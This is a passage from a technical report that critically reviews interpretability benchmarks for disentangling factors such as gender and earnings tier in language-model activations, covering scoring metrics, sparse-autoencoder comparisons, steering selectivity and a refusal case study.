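Informativeness needs a chance level too. According to Mueller and colleagues, the standard code uses the predictor's accuracy. Always guessing "man" would be right for about 54% of biographies. If each tier had a third of the biographies, always guessing the same tier would be right for 33%. A representation with no information would then score about 0.44, the average of the two. If half the biographies were in the medium tier, it would score about 0.52. An informativeness of 0.5 may mean that the method found nothing.

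### Testing for leaks directly

Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, argue that both $R^2$ and MCC are unsuitable when one factor causes another. Suppose $z_2 = a z_1 + e$, where $e$ is independent noise, and a learned dimension follows $z_1$ perfectly. It contains nothing about $z_2$ beyond what $z_1$ implies, but it still predicts $z_2$ with

$$R^2 = \frac{a^2\,\text{var}(z_1)}{a^2\,\text{var}(z_1) + \text{var}(e)}$$

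If $a = 1$ and the noise has a quarter of the variance of $z_1$, this is 0.8. The number reflects the link between the factors and doesn't show whether the method blended them. They make a similar objection to MCC but overstate it. They say a blend of two causally related factors would get an MCC of 1, but the formula of Joshi and colleagues shows that this is true only as the correlation approaches 1 or −1.

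As an alternative, they propose T-MEX, short for "test-based measurement exclusivity". The builder first writes down which factor each learned dimension should follow. For each dimension and factor, a statistical test then checks whether the two are related when the other factors are held fixed. The score is the number of tests whose result differs from the expected pattern, so lower is better. Even a perfect representation won't always score 0, because the tests can give wrong results. With two factors and two dimensions, two pairs should be unrelated. At the usual 5% error rate, and if the tests detect every real relation, a perfect representation would average at most $2 \times 0.05 = 0.1$.

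Yao and colleagues tried this on simulated data with three hidden factors that influence one another, using a method that should learn only $z_1$. Model A was fully trained, for 50,001 steps, and model B was trained for only 51. Model C was model A with some of $z_2$ and $z_3$ deliberately added. The scores are averages over 50 datasets of 4,096 samples each.

| Model | T-MEX | $R^2$ for $z_1$ | $R^2$ for $z_2$ | $R^2$ for $z_3$ |
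|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (fully trained) | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| B (barely trained) | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| C (deliberately contaminated) | 2.00 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

$R^2$ would wrongly rank model C as less contaminated than model A, because C predicts the unwanted factors less well, whereas T-MEX ranks the two models correctly. The team also trained 2,400 classifiers to detect grooming in videos of ants, in order to estimate how a treatment affected it. Among classifiers with over 80% accuracy, those with a T-MEX of 0 gave less biased estimates on average than those with a T-MEX of 1 ($p = 0.0047$).

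Holding a continuous factor fixed is statistically difficult, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that no valid test can detect every kind of dependence. Discrete factors are easier to hold fixed. In the biographies, the builder can compare the tier dimension's values for men and women within each tier, then compare the gender dimension's values across tiers within each gender.

T-MEX counts leaks without measuring their size, and a large test set makes even tiny leaks detectable. With 1,500 men and 1,500 women, a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation would usually count as a failure. Reporting the size of each difference as well is more useful.

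The other difficulty is that gender and occupation are still correlated within a tier. A tier dimension that is slightly lower for nurses than for accountants will also differ between men and women, even if it doesn't respond to gender. Repeating the comparison within single occupations, where there are enough biographies, would help to show whether the dimension responds to gender or only to occupation.

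Joshi and colleagues tested T-MEX and rated it a partial pass on correlated factors and noise, and a fail on missing factors and extra dimensions. It is therefore best used alongside the other scores.

### A scoring procedure

The builder should report MCC, $D$, $C$ and $I$ together, because they fail in different ways and the pattern among them is often more useful than any one score. High $I$ with low $D$ suggests the method kept the information but blended the factors. High $D$ with low $C$ suggests it split a factor across several dimensions. Low $I$ suggests it lost a factor, in which case the other scores mean little. The builder should also list the results for gender and tier separately, because a method can fail completely on one factor without the average showing it. The within-tier comparisons from the previous section can show where a blend occurs.

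Joshi and colleagues recommend calculating every score on random numbers with the same number of dimensions and samples. This measures the noise floor directly, without relying on the formula. A second baseline should combine the real activations using random weights. If the language model encodes gender strongly, some random combinations will track gender fairly well, and a method deserves no credit for matching them. Mueller and colleagues include an SAE with random weights for this purpose, as well as the raw activations.

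**A supervised probe can serve as an upper reference.** Trained on the true labels, it shows roughly how well any method could read the factors from these activations. If the probe reaches an MCC of only 0.82, a method that scores 0.80 has little room to improve. The builder can score the outputs of the gender probe and the tier probe as two learned dimensions, like any others.

The probe's result is a reference point, not a strict maximum. In Mueller and colleagues' experiments, probes did better than SAEs until the correlation between two concepts in the training data reached about 0.9. A probe can also be accurate for the wrong reason. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026), which uses the same biographies, warns that a concept probe's output can encode gender and still pass accuracy checks. A tier probe might rely on gender, so the builder should check its $D$ as well as its accuracy.

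**Results should include how the factors are correlated.** A table of the six combinations of gender and tier, for both training and test data, is enough for readers to judge how far MCC might be inflated. Scoring the method on a balanced test set is better still. Mueller and colleagues did this with 1,007 test sentences in which the concepts were uncorrelated, and varied the correlation between two concepts in the training data from 0 to 1. This showed the correlation at which each method began to confuse the concepts. A builder could do the same by choosing which biographies to include in training, as long as there are enough with the rarest combinations.

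**Model selection should not use the true factors.** Every method has settings, such as the number of layers in its network or the layer of the language model it reads. Choosing them by how well they disentangle the true factors indirectly uses the answers the method is supposed to find. Goyal and colleagues chose the size of their network this way. The builder can instead choose the settings that best predict the behaviour classes, which would also be available for a real model.

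The same applies to choosing features from an SAE. Goyal and colleagues first took the two features that best predicted the behaviour class, which requires no knowledge of the factors. They then took the feature that best predicted each true factor and called the result a ceiling. The ceiling shows whether good features exist in the SAE, while the first selection is closer to what a researcher could find in practice.

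## What the biography-and-earnings benchmark found

Goyal and colleagues built the biography benchmark to test their own method for finding the factors behind a model's behaviour. On Llama-3.1-8B, the method scored 0.81 on MCC and 0.86 on disentanglement, while a similar network without the method's main constraint scored 0.54 and 0.05. The gap in disentanglement was also above 0.7 on the other two models they tested. The paper gives much weaker evidence comparing the method with SAEs, and none comparing it with a supervised probe.

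The scores in this section come from the version that Goyal and colleagues submitted for review. The paper later appeared at NeurIPS 2025, and its final tables may differ.

### How the method works

The method adds a small network, called a bottleneck, on top of the language model's final layer. The bottleneck $\tau$ reduces the model's activations for a biography, $g(x)$, to two numbers, $\hat z = \tau(g(x))$. Ideally, one number varies with gender and the other with earnings tier. The training objective has two parts.

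The first part trains a single linear layer to predict the behaviour class from the two numbers. The layer can predict well only if the bottleneck keeps information about the class, but the bottleneck can discard everything else, such as the person's city. Training for prediction alone can still leave the two factors blended.

The second part, the contrastive term, is meant to separate them. For two classes $k$ and $l$, the method guesses a shift $\hat\delta_{kl}$ that changes only one of the two dimensions. It then looks for a pair of biographies, one from each class, whose difference is close to that shift, and minimises

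$$\min_{i,j}\,\lVert \hat z_{l,j} - \hat z_{k,i} - \hat\delta_{kl} \rVert^2$$

where $\hat z_{k,i}$ is the representation of biography $i$ in class $k$.

For example, suppose the medium tier is coded as 0, men as 1 and women as −1. In a disentangled representation $(t, g)$, a male accountant is at $(0, 1)$ and a female accountant at $(0, -1)$. They differ only in the second dimension, so a one-dimensional shift fits perfectly and the penalty is zero. In the blended representation $(t+g,\; t-g)$, they are at $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$. They differ in both dimensions, so the best one-dimensional shift leaves a penalty of 4.

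The formula uses only the best-matching pair because many pairs differ in both factors, such as a high-earning woman and a medium-earning man. Goyal and colleagues also require the guessed shifts to cover both dimensions. Otherwise the network could place all four classes along a single line and leave the second dimension unused.

Their implementation is slightly stricter than the formula. It takes one biography, samples five from the other class, and keeps the closest of the five. If the first biography describes a high-earning woman and the other class is medium-earning men, all five differ from hers in both factors, so even a perfect representation gets a penalty. This may be one reason the scores are below 1.

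### Scores on the biographies

Goyal and colleagues tested DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT with 66 million parameters, and the much larger Qwen-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained the models for three passes through the 14,000 training biographies.

They compared the method with two baselines that lack its contrastive term. The first, autoencoding, trains the bottleneck to keep enough information to reconstruct its input. The second adds the task of predicting the behaviour class.

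| Training | Model | MCC | $D$ | $C$ | $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoding | DistilBERT | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.57 |
| | Qwen-7B | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.57 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| Autoencoding and prediction | DistilBERT | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| | Qwen-7B | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.83 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| Prediction and contrastive term | DistilBERT | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
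| | Qwen-7B | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

Autoencoding alone gave an informativeness of about 0.5, which is close to chance here. Goyal and colleagues suggest that a biography contains so much information that the bottleneck has no basis for selecting which parts to keep. Adding prediction raised informativeness to about 0.84 but left disentanglement near zero for the two larger models, and only the full method separated the factors.

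The second baseline is an imperfect control because the full method adds the contrastive term and, in its objective as written, also drops reconstruction. A run with prediction alone would have isolated the effect of the contrastive term.

The informativeness scores offer a clue to what that term does. The earnings tier can always be inferred from the behaviour class, but gender can be inferred only for medium earners. Suppose each tier has a third of the biographies and equal numbers of men and women. A representation containing only the information in the behaviour class would predict tier perfectly and gender with 67% accuracy, because it would be right for all medium earners and at chance for everyone else. If informativeness measures accuracy, the average over tier and gender is 0.83, almost exactly what the prediction baseline scored.

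The full method scored 0.97 to 0.99, so it must have learned the gender of high and low earners too, although the labels give almost no direct information about it. The contrastive term probably explains this. It requires some high earners to differ from medium-earning men only in tier and others to differ from medium-earning women only in tier, so the network has to spread high earners out along the gender dimension. The easiest way to place everyone else is by gender, as the network already does for medium earners, although the objective doesn't specify each person's position.

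On Qwen-7B, disentanglement rose from 0.06 to 0.80, while MCC rose only from 0.69 to 0.79. MCC stayed below 0.9 for all three models, even though disentanglement reached 0.91. Variation within each group or uneven spacing between the three tiers could have lowered MCC without any blending. Blending is unlikely to be the main cause, because blending strong enough to lower MCC that far would normally lower disentanglement much more.

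The smallest model got the best scores. One possible reason is that the gender half of the task is easy. SHIFT is a technique that removes gender bias from an occupation classifier by switching off SAE features. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that it is enough to switch off features immediately after the embedding layer, before the model has combined any words with their context. Individual words such as "she" are apparently sufficient to detect gender in these biographies, and even a small model can represent those.

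### Comparison with fully synthetic data

Goyal and colleagues also ran the method on numbers generated from two or three known factors. They drew 20,000 samples of the factors from bell curves and mixed each sample into six to nine observed numbers. In the linear version, the observed numbers are weighted sums such as $2z_0 + z_1$. In the nonlinear sparse version, each depends on a single factor, as in $2z_0 + 3z_0^2$. In the nonlinear non-sparse version, many depend on several factors, as in $z_0^2 z_1$. They replaced the language model with a small autoencoder trained on these numbers.

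| Factors | Mixing | MCC without the contrastive term | MCC with it | $D$ without | $D$ with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Linear | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Nonlinear, sparse | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| 2 | Nonlinear, non-sparse | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| 3 | Linear | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.99 |
| 3 | Nonlinear, sparse | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| 3 | Nonlinear, non-sparse | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.89 |

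The method did best on linear mixing and somewhat worse as the mixing became more complicated. Its disentanglement on the biographies (0.80 to 0.91) was close to its scores on the hardest synthetic data (0.89 and 0.90), so moving from a few formulas to a real language model lowered disentanglement surprisingly little.

Informativeness was 1.0 in nearly every synthetic run, including those without the contrastive term. The synthetic data have two factors and six observed numbers, with nothing irrelevant to discard, so the bottleneck can keep everything. They therefore test only whether a method can separate factors it has already captured, while the biographies also test whether it can find those factors among everything else in the activations.

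The synthetic results have one advantage over the biography results, because Goyal and colleagues fixed the size of the bottleneck in advance for the synthetic data but used the true factors to choose it for the biographies.

### Tuning with the true factors

For the biographies, Goyal and colleagues tried bottlenecks with 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers and widths of 64, 128, 256 or 512. They chose the combination with the best disentanglement on the validation set, so the true factors affected the result even though the method never trained on them.

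*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) argues against choosing models this way. If a researcher has enough labels to calculate the score, the fair comparison is with methods that train on those labels. The paper adds that finding one good setting among many shows only that a good model exists, which doesn't help someone without labels find it.

How much this matters depends on how much the scores of the 16 combinations differed. If they all scored between 0.80 and 0.86, a researcher could pick any of them, but if most scored near 0.3, a researcher without the true factors would be unlikely to match the reported result. Goyal and colleagues report only the chosen setting's score, so the typical score is unknown.

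Tuning is less likely to explain the gap between the method and its baselines, because all three had similar running times, which suggests that the baselines went through the same search. If so, the prediction baseline scored 0.05 on Llama after tuning for disentanglement, and no choice of network size could match the effect of the contrastive term.

### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

For the SAE comparison, Goyal and colleagues drew on *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), a public collection of 256 SAEs trained on Llama-3.1-8B. The collection covers four positions in each of the model's 32 layers, and each SAE has about 32,000 or 128,000 features. Goyal and colleagues used the 64 SAEs that read the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to.

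They scored each SAE's full set of features, the two features that best predicted the behaviour class, and, as a ceiling, the best feature for gender and the best for tier. The table gives the highest disentanglement in any layer, with that layer's informativeness in brackets.

| Features scored | 32,000-feature SAEs | 128,000-feature SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.68 (0.96) | 0.68 (0.97) |
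| Two most predictive of the class | 0.49 (0.56) | 0.66 (0.54) |
| Best feature for each factor | 0.76 (0.62) | 0.73 (0.59) |

All of these are below the method's 0.86 on the same model. Goyal and colleagues use 0.49 to represent SAEs in their main table, although the larger SAEs reached 0.66 in the same test. But 0.49 is also generous, because it comes from the best layer, and the average over layers was 0.08.

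The bracketed informativeness scores are a bigger problem. With two features, they were between 0.54 and 0.62, not far above chance, so the features contained little information about at least one of the factors. Disentanglement means little when informativeness is that low, so these rows are weak evidence about whether the SAEs blended gender with tier. They mainly show that two SAE features were too few.

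Goyal and colleagues suspected that each factor needs several SAE features because the features are finer-grained than the factors. Mueller and colleagues similarly found that, on their generated sentences, probe accuracy generally levelled off at about ten SAE features. To allow for this, Goyal and colleagues added features until informativeness reached at least 0.95. Disentanglement was still only 0.41 on average and 0.46 at best. This is the most convincing part of the comparison, because these features contained the information but still didn't separate it cleanly.

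The single best features are surprisingly uninformative about gender. It is easy to read from individual words, so a feature that responds to "she" should predict it very well. But an SAE produces a separate set of feature values for every token, and Goyal and colleagues don't say how they combined them. If they used only the last token of each biography, for example, they would usually miss a feature that is active only on pronouns. Taking each feature's highest value anywhere in the text could give quite different results.

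Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that an SAE provides no natural way to tell which of its features matter for a particular behaviour, and they describe their own selection strategies as ad hoc. They also say that a direct comparison is limited because the SAEs were not trained to predict the behaviour class. To make the SAEs reusable for many purposes, He and colleagues trained them without labels on general text from SlimPajama, a large public dataset. Goyal and colleagues trained their bottleneck on 14,000 labelled biographies, and it has to be retrained for every new behaviour.

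*SAEBench* (2025), a collection of SAE tests, includes another test that uses the same corpus. It trains a classifier to distinguish two occupations, such as professor and nurse, on data where gender reveals the occupation. It then removes the SAE features most closely linked to gender and checks whether the classifier gets better at recognising occupation. In principle, this shows whether an SAE separates gender from occupation. But *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* found that the score can fall as an SAE trains for longer and recommends against using it, so the test can't establish how well SAEs separate the two factors.

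### The missing supervised probe

Goyal and colleagues call their method unsupervised because it doesn't use gender or tier labels, but the behaviour classes contain much of the same information. The paper doesn't include a supervised baseline, which would show how much of the score comes from the behaviour classes and how much from the contrastive term.

The obvious baseline is a pair of probes trained on the true factors. Mueller and colleagues found that such probes usually did much better than SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes built on SAE features with simpler ones in difficult conditions, including scarce data and mislabelled examples. The SAE probes sometimes won on individual datasets, but adding them to the simpler methods did not consistently improve results. Beating SAEs is therefore a fairly easy test for a method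 that trains on labels.

A second baseline would need only the behaviour classes. A researcher could train one probe to distinguish medium-earning men from medium-earning women and another to distinguish high earners from low earners. Applied to all the biographies, the first probe would probably predict gender and the second would probably predict earnings tier. Someone who didn't know the rule would have to guess which pairs of classes to use, but four classes make only six pairs. If this baseline also scored around 0.86, the method's main advantage would be that it finds the right pairs automatically, which would still be useful, especially with more classes and factors.

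### Whether the language model's weights were frozen

Mueller and colleagues state that they froze their language models' weights, so training the interpretability method couldn't change the models. Goyal and colleagues don't say whether they did the same.

If the weights weren't frozen, training could have changed the language model so that gender and tier became easier to separate. The scores would then apply to a model adapted to the benchmark instead of the original one. The SAE comparison would also be unfair, because the Llama Scope SAEs were made for the original Llama.

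The paper gives some indirect evidence that the language model's weights were frozen. In the paper's equations, training adjusts the bottleneck, the predictor and the guessed shifts, but not the language model. The hardware also suggests this for the larger models. Goyal and colleagues trained on four graphics cards with 12 GB of memory each, or 48 GB in total. Training with AdamW, their optimiser, normally requires storing four numbers per weight: the weight itself, its gradient and two running averages. For 8 billion weights at two bytes per number, that is 64 GB. They could have moved some of these numbers to the machine's main memory, but training only the bottleneck would have been much easier.

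This argument doesn't apply to DistilBERT, which would easily fit on one card. If its weights changed during training, that could be another reason it scored highest. The code that Goyal and colleagues submitted with the paper should show whether they changed.

### One test set and no repeated training

Goyal and colleagues tested for statistical significance by dividing the 3,000 test biographies into five parts of about 600 each, calculating every score on each part, and comparing methods using t-tests with a threshold of 0.05.

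This shows whether the difference between two trained networks would also appear on other biographies. It doesn't show whether the difference would remain if the networks were trained again from different random starting values, and the paper reports no repeated runs. Training randomness can matter. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* describes how David Chanin trained four similar SAE designs three times each and found that, on several scores, a different design came first each time.

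The difference between 0.86 and 0.05 is too large for this to be a serious worry, particularly since similar gaps appeared on all three models. Smaller differences are less reliable, and repeated training might reverse the order of DistilBERT (0.91) and Llama (0.86) or narrow the gap between the method and the SAE ceiling of 0.76.

### The refusal case study

Goyal and colleagues also applied the method to refusing requests, a real behaviour whose true factors nobody knows. They collected 500 prompts of each of three kinds: harmful requests from four safety datasets, ordinary harmless requests from the Alpaca dataset, and "pseudo-harmful" requests from OR-Bench, which look harmful but aren't. They estimated the probability of refusal from phrases such as "I am sorry" and "I cannot", then clustered the prompts into three behaviour classes with high, medium and low probabilities. They gave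 the method these classes but didn't tell it which kind each prompt was.

Goyal and colleagues plotted the two learned dimensions for Llama-3.1-8B. With autoencoding alone, the three kinds of prompt overlapped. Adding prediction separated them into clusters, but neighbouring clusters differed in both dimensions. With the contrastive term, the clusters lined up with the axes, and the researchers interpreted the first dimension as harmfulness and the second as topic. The plot for Qwen-7B was similar.

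The separation into three kinds is a real result because the labels contained only refusal probabilities. The alignment with the axes is much weaker evidence, because the contrastive term rewards representations in which some prompts from different classes differ in only one dimension. It would tend to produce this pattern whether or not refusal depended on two separate factors. So the plot can't really test the sparsity assumption, although Goyal and colleagues say the case study suggests that it suits naturally occurring data.

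The names of the dimensions are also uncertain. They fit the prompts, since harmful and pseudo-harmful prompts share topics but differ in harmfulness, while pseudo-harmful and harmless prompts differ mainly in topic. But the three kinds come from different datasets, so "topic" could partly reflect writing style or length. The data also lacks a fourth group, harmful requests that look harmless, which would show whether the two dimensions can vary independently. Joshi and colleagues make a related point about another method, which can't separate two concepts that always change together in the data.

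The refusal study had no known true factors, so Goyal and colleagues couldn't choose the bottleneck's size by disentanglement. They reused the settings that had worked best on the biographies, which had 14,000 training texts and four classes, whereas the refusal study had 1,050 training prompts and three classes. Locatello and colleagues couldn't reliably identify good models without true labels, even when they reused good settings from another image dataset. Their methods used no labels, so the problem may be smaller here. Repeating the refusal study with all 16 bottleneck sizes would show whether the two dimensions keep the same meaning.

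## Whether the known factors say anything about the language model

The benchmark scores measure how well a method recovers gender and earnings tier from a language model's activations. They don't show that the model uses either factor to decide whether someone earns six figures. Goyal and colleagues simulated the behaviour with a rule that depends entirely on the two factors, so they didn't need the models' own answers. The rule gives DistilBERT, Qwen-7B and Llama-3.1-8B the same labels, although the three models could respond to the question very differently. DistilBERT learned to fill in missing words and isn't designed to answer questions.

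The toy activations from the start of the report show why the scores can't settle this. A model stores $a_1 = t + g$ and $a_2 = t - g$, where $t$ is the tier and $g$ is gender. Suppose two models have these same activations but turn them into an answer differently:

$$\text{Model A: } \log\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})} = a_1 + a_2 = 2t, \qquad \text{Model B: } \log\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})} = 2a_1 = 2t + 2g$$

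Model A ignores gender and model B uses it. A method that returns $(a_1 + a_2)/2$ and $(a_1 - a_2)/2$ recovers both factors perfectly from either model. MCC and DCI depend only on the factors and on what the method extracts from the activations, so they are the same for both models.

### Present, isolated and used

A good score could support three different claims, which need different evidence:

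| Claim | Evidence needed | Does the benchmark test it? |
|---|---|---|
| The factor is present in the activations | A predictor can read it from them | Yes, mainly through informativeness |
| The method isolates the factor | One learned dimension follows it and not the other factor | Yes, through MCC, disentanglement and completeness |
| The model acts on the factor | The model's answer changes when its representation of the factor changes | No |

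The benchmark is mainly meant to test the second claim. Researchers who study bias usually care most about the third, and there is good evidence that a factor can be present without being used.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some on ordinary data and others only on pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. They then trained probes to read tense from the models' representations of new sentences. For one type of model, the probe was right 82.9% of the time when the model had been trained on ordinary data and 82.8% when it had been trained only on past-tense pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

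Much of this information was already in the word vectors the models started with, which came from earlier training on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started their simplest model with random vectors instead, the tense probe's accuracy fell from 83.7% to 60.1%.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied models trained on sequences of nested brackets. Probes of the activations could read how deeply nested a position was, its distance from other positions in the nesting structure, and which open bracket had to close next. Removing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on the models' performance, but blocking their attention to the bracket that had to close next ruined it. The interventions differed in kind, so the comparison is slightly uneven, but it suggests the models barely relied on the depth and distance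 directions.

### Biographies have no counterfactual versions

The second limit comes from using real text. In the proof behind the method, giving a male accountant a lawyer's earnings tier changes one entry in a list of factors. But there is no biography of the same man as a lawyer, so the method uses pairs of real biographies, which Goyal and colleagues call "pseudo" counterfactual pairs. The people in each pair also differ in name, city and career, and the method has to learn to ignore these differences.

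An editor can easily change the gender in the invented biography of the nurse Nancy Lee by replacing "she" with "he" and "Nancy" with "Nathan" and leaving the rest alone. Moving her to the high earnings tier is much harder. To make her a lawyer, the editor would have to replace her job title, her experience in "weight loss surgery, patient support, education, and diabetes", and perhaps her degree. Many rewrites would be equally plausible, and each would change the vocabulary and tone as well as the tier. If a model's answer then changed, it would be hard to attribute the change to earnings.

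The editor would also have to decide what gender causes. If being a woman made Nancy more likely to become a nurse, some counterfactuals that make her a man should also change her occupation. The benchmark avoids this question by treating gender and tier as separate inputs to the rule.

Without counterfactual texts, it is hard to distinguish a factor from wording that merely correlates with it. For each occupation, De-Arteaga and colleagues measured how much more often a classifier identified the occupation correctly for women than for men, and compared this gap with the share of women in the occupation. For a classifier based on word counts, the correlation was 0.85. Deleting names, pronouns and titles lowered it only to 0.74, because other words still carried information about gender.

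Such wording could produce a high score on its own. Jourdan's RoBERTa classifier predicted gender with over 90% accuracy from biographies without the explicit gender words. If men and women are equally common and errors are equally likely for both, a two-valued dimension that matches gender in 90% of texts has a correlation of $2 \times 0.9 - 1 = 0.8$ with gender. The method's MCC on Llama was 0.81. A dimension that did not depend on pronouns could therefore match gender about as well as the method matched the two factors on average.

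For gender, a benchmark builder could test whether a dimension follows explicit gender words by swapping the names and pronouns in the test biographies. The dimension's value should reverse if it follows those words and hardly change if it follows other wording. Earnings tier has no equally simple edit.

### High scores and unselective steering

Mueller and colleagues tested directly whether features that score well can also be used to control one concept at a time. Their generated sentences came from a grammar that gave each one four labels:

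- voice (active or passive);
- tense (present or past);
- sentiment (positive, neutral or negative);
- domain (news, science, fantasy or other).

"The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is an active, present-tense, positive sentence about science. The training set had 382,459 sentences. To correlate two concepts, the researchers included more sentences that combined them, such as positive sentences about science.

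They applied SAEs and probes to two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The SAEs included standard ReLU SAEs, Top-K SAEs (which keep only a fixed number of the most active features), and sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs). SSAEs learn from differences between pairs of sentences and, like Goyal and colleagues' method, have an identifiability proof.

The SAEs scored high on disentanglement and informativeness but low on completeness. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected that steering a feature might have too little effect on its own concept but would rarely affect other concepts.

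For each concept value, they took the feature most correlated with it and set that feature to five times its highest value in the training data. A probe on the model's final layer then measured how the log-odds of every concept value changed. Let $\Delta_{ij}$ be the change in value $j$ when the researchers steer the feature for value $i$. The selectivity of that feature is

$$\frac{|\Delta_{ii}|}{\sum_j |\Delta_{ij}|}$$

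where $j$ runs over the values of the other three concepts. Independence reverses the comparison. It divides the same effect on value $i$ by the total effect that the other concepts' features have on value $i$. Neither score has a maximum of 1. The table gives the mean for each design, with the best single result in brackets:

| SAE | Correlation in training | Pythia: independence | Pythia: selectivity | Gemma: independence | Gemma: selectivity |
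|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.24 (0.49) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 (0.40) | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.23 (0.62) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.43 (0.65) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.49 (0.55) | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.76 (1.25) | 0.67 (0.85) |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.50 (1.67) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.37 (0.71) | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.72 (1.21) | 0.36 (0.83) |

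A selectivity of 0.29 means that the unintended effects add up to about 3.4 times the intended one. The total is large partly because it covers seven to nine of the four concepts' eleven values. Spread over eight values, each unintended effect would average about 43% of the intended one, which is still a lot for features that seemed to represent one concept each.

Although the SSAEs have an identifiability proof, they were no more selective than the Top-K design. The designs aren't strictly comparable, since the SSAEs used the models' final layer and the others used a middle layer. Still, the result suggests that the method of Goyal and colleagues may not control a model selectively either, because its proof also covers only the recovery of factors.

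#### Why the scores and the steering disagree

Choosing the wrong features could explain the disagreement, since the features that detect a concept in the input may differ from those that control it in the output. Mueller and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the features that had the largest estimated effect on the final-layer probe. This produced larger effects but slightly lower selectivity.

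Interactions between features don't explain it either. When the researchers steered two features at once, the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, with $R^2$ between 0.98 and 1.00. Suppose one feature raises "science" by 3 and "positive" by 1, and another raises "positive" by 3 and "science" by 1. Steering both features raises each concept by 4, so the effects add up exactly even though each feature affects both concepts.

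A more likely explanation is that the two tests measure different parts of an SAE. Disentanglement depends on when a feature is active, while steering depends on the direction that turning the feature up adds to the activations. A feature could be active only for science sentences and still add a direction that later layers partly process as positive sentiment. The language model itself may also link the two concepts, in which case even a perfect feature for one would affect the other.

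The steering test has weaknesses too. It steered at five times a feature's highest value, which is strong, and weaker steering might have been more selective. The main results also come from a probe, not from the text the models wrote. The researchers did check a few examples of that text. Gemma continued "Once upon a time" with a story about a box of pencils, but after they steered the science feature, it wrote about a girl with a genetic heart condition. Steering can therefore change what the model writes, but a few examples can't show how selective the change is.

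### Stating what a score is evidence for

The 2026 position paper by Joshi and colleagues, subtitled "Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise", proposes a general way to avoid confusing these claims. Researchers should state three things:

- the estimand, which is the exact quantity that would answer their question;
- the intervention class, which is the set of changes to the model that could reveal this quantity;
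- the equivalence class, which is the set of explanations that the evidence can't tell apart.

For the biographies, the benchmark estimates a correlation between a learned dimension and a factor, such as $\text{corr}(\hat z_1, t)$. Someone worried about how the model answers would want a different quantity:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(\text{yes} \mid do(\hat z_1 := \hat z_1 + \delta),\, x)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[P(\text{yes} \mid x)\big]$$

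This is the average change in the probability of "yes" when a researcher shifts the model's representation of tier by $\delta$. The relevant interventions change the activations, and the benchmark includes none. The benchmark's evidence can't distinguish models A and B, so they are in the same equivalence class.

Joshi and colleagues apply the same reasoning to refusal. Changing a model's activations may change how often it refuses, but this doesn't show that researchers have found the only refusal mechanism, or that the intervention will work on new kinds of harmful prompt. Successful steering shows only that a direction can control the behaviour. The direction might mix several concepts or act through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

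A review of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. That share depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers use loosely, so it is better evidence of unclear language than of wrong findings.

The word "causal" can create the same confusion. Goyal and colleagues report in their abstract that their method recovers "ground-truth causal factors" in semi-synthetic settings. This is accurate if "causal" means causing the simulated label, but a reader could easily take it to mean causing Llama's answers.

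### What a failure shows

The benchmark is still useful. If a method can't separate two factors when the builder knows them and has written a rule to suit the method, there is little reason to trust it on a behaviour whose causes nobody knows. The prediction baseline had a disentanglement of 0.05 on Llama, so researchers shouldn't interpret the baseline's dimensions one at a time without other evidence, whether the behaviour is a simulated salary answer or a real refusal. This conclusion doesn't depend on whether Llama uses gender or tier.

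A failure counts against the method only if a supervised probe can read the factors from the same activations.

Sometimes it is also enough to know that a factor is present in a model's representations. Ravichander and colleagues point out that probes are useful when another system will reuse those representations. If a company feeds Llama's activations into a hiring tool, the tool could learn to use gender even if gender never affects Llama's own answers.

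A more pragmatic view is that researchers should judge methods by whether they succeed on well-chosen practical tasks, rather than by whether they find the true variables. Joshi and colleagues discuss a version of this view from Neel Nanda and others, and reply that success on one task supports conclusions about another only if it rules out explanations that work on the first and fail on the second. They have a point, but the pragmatic view still offers a sensible standard for the biographies. If researchers want to use the method to predict or change a model's answers, they can test whether it does so.

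### Using the model's own answers

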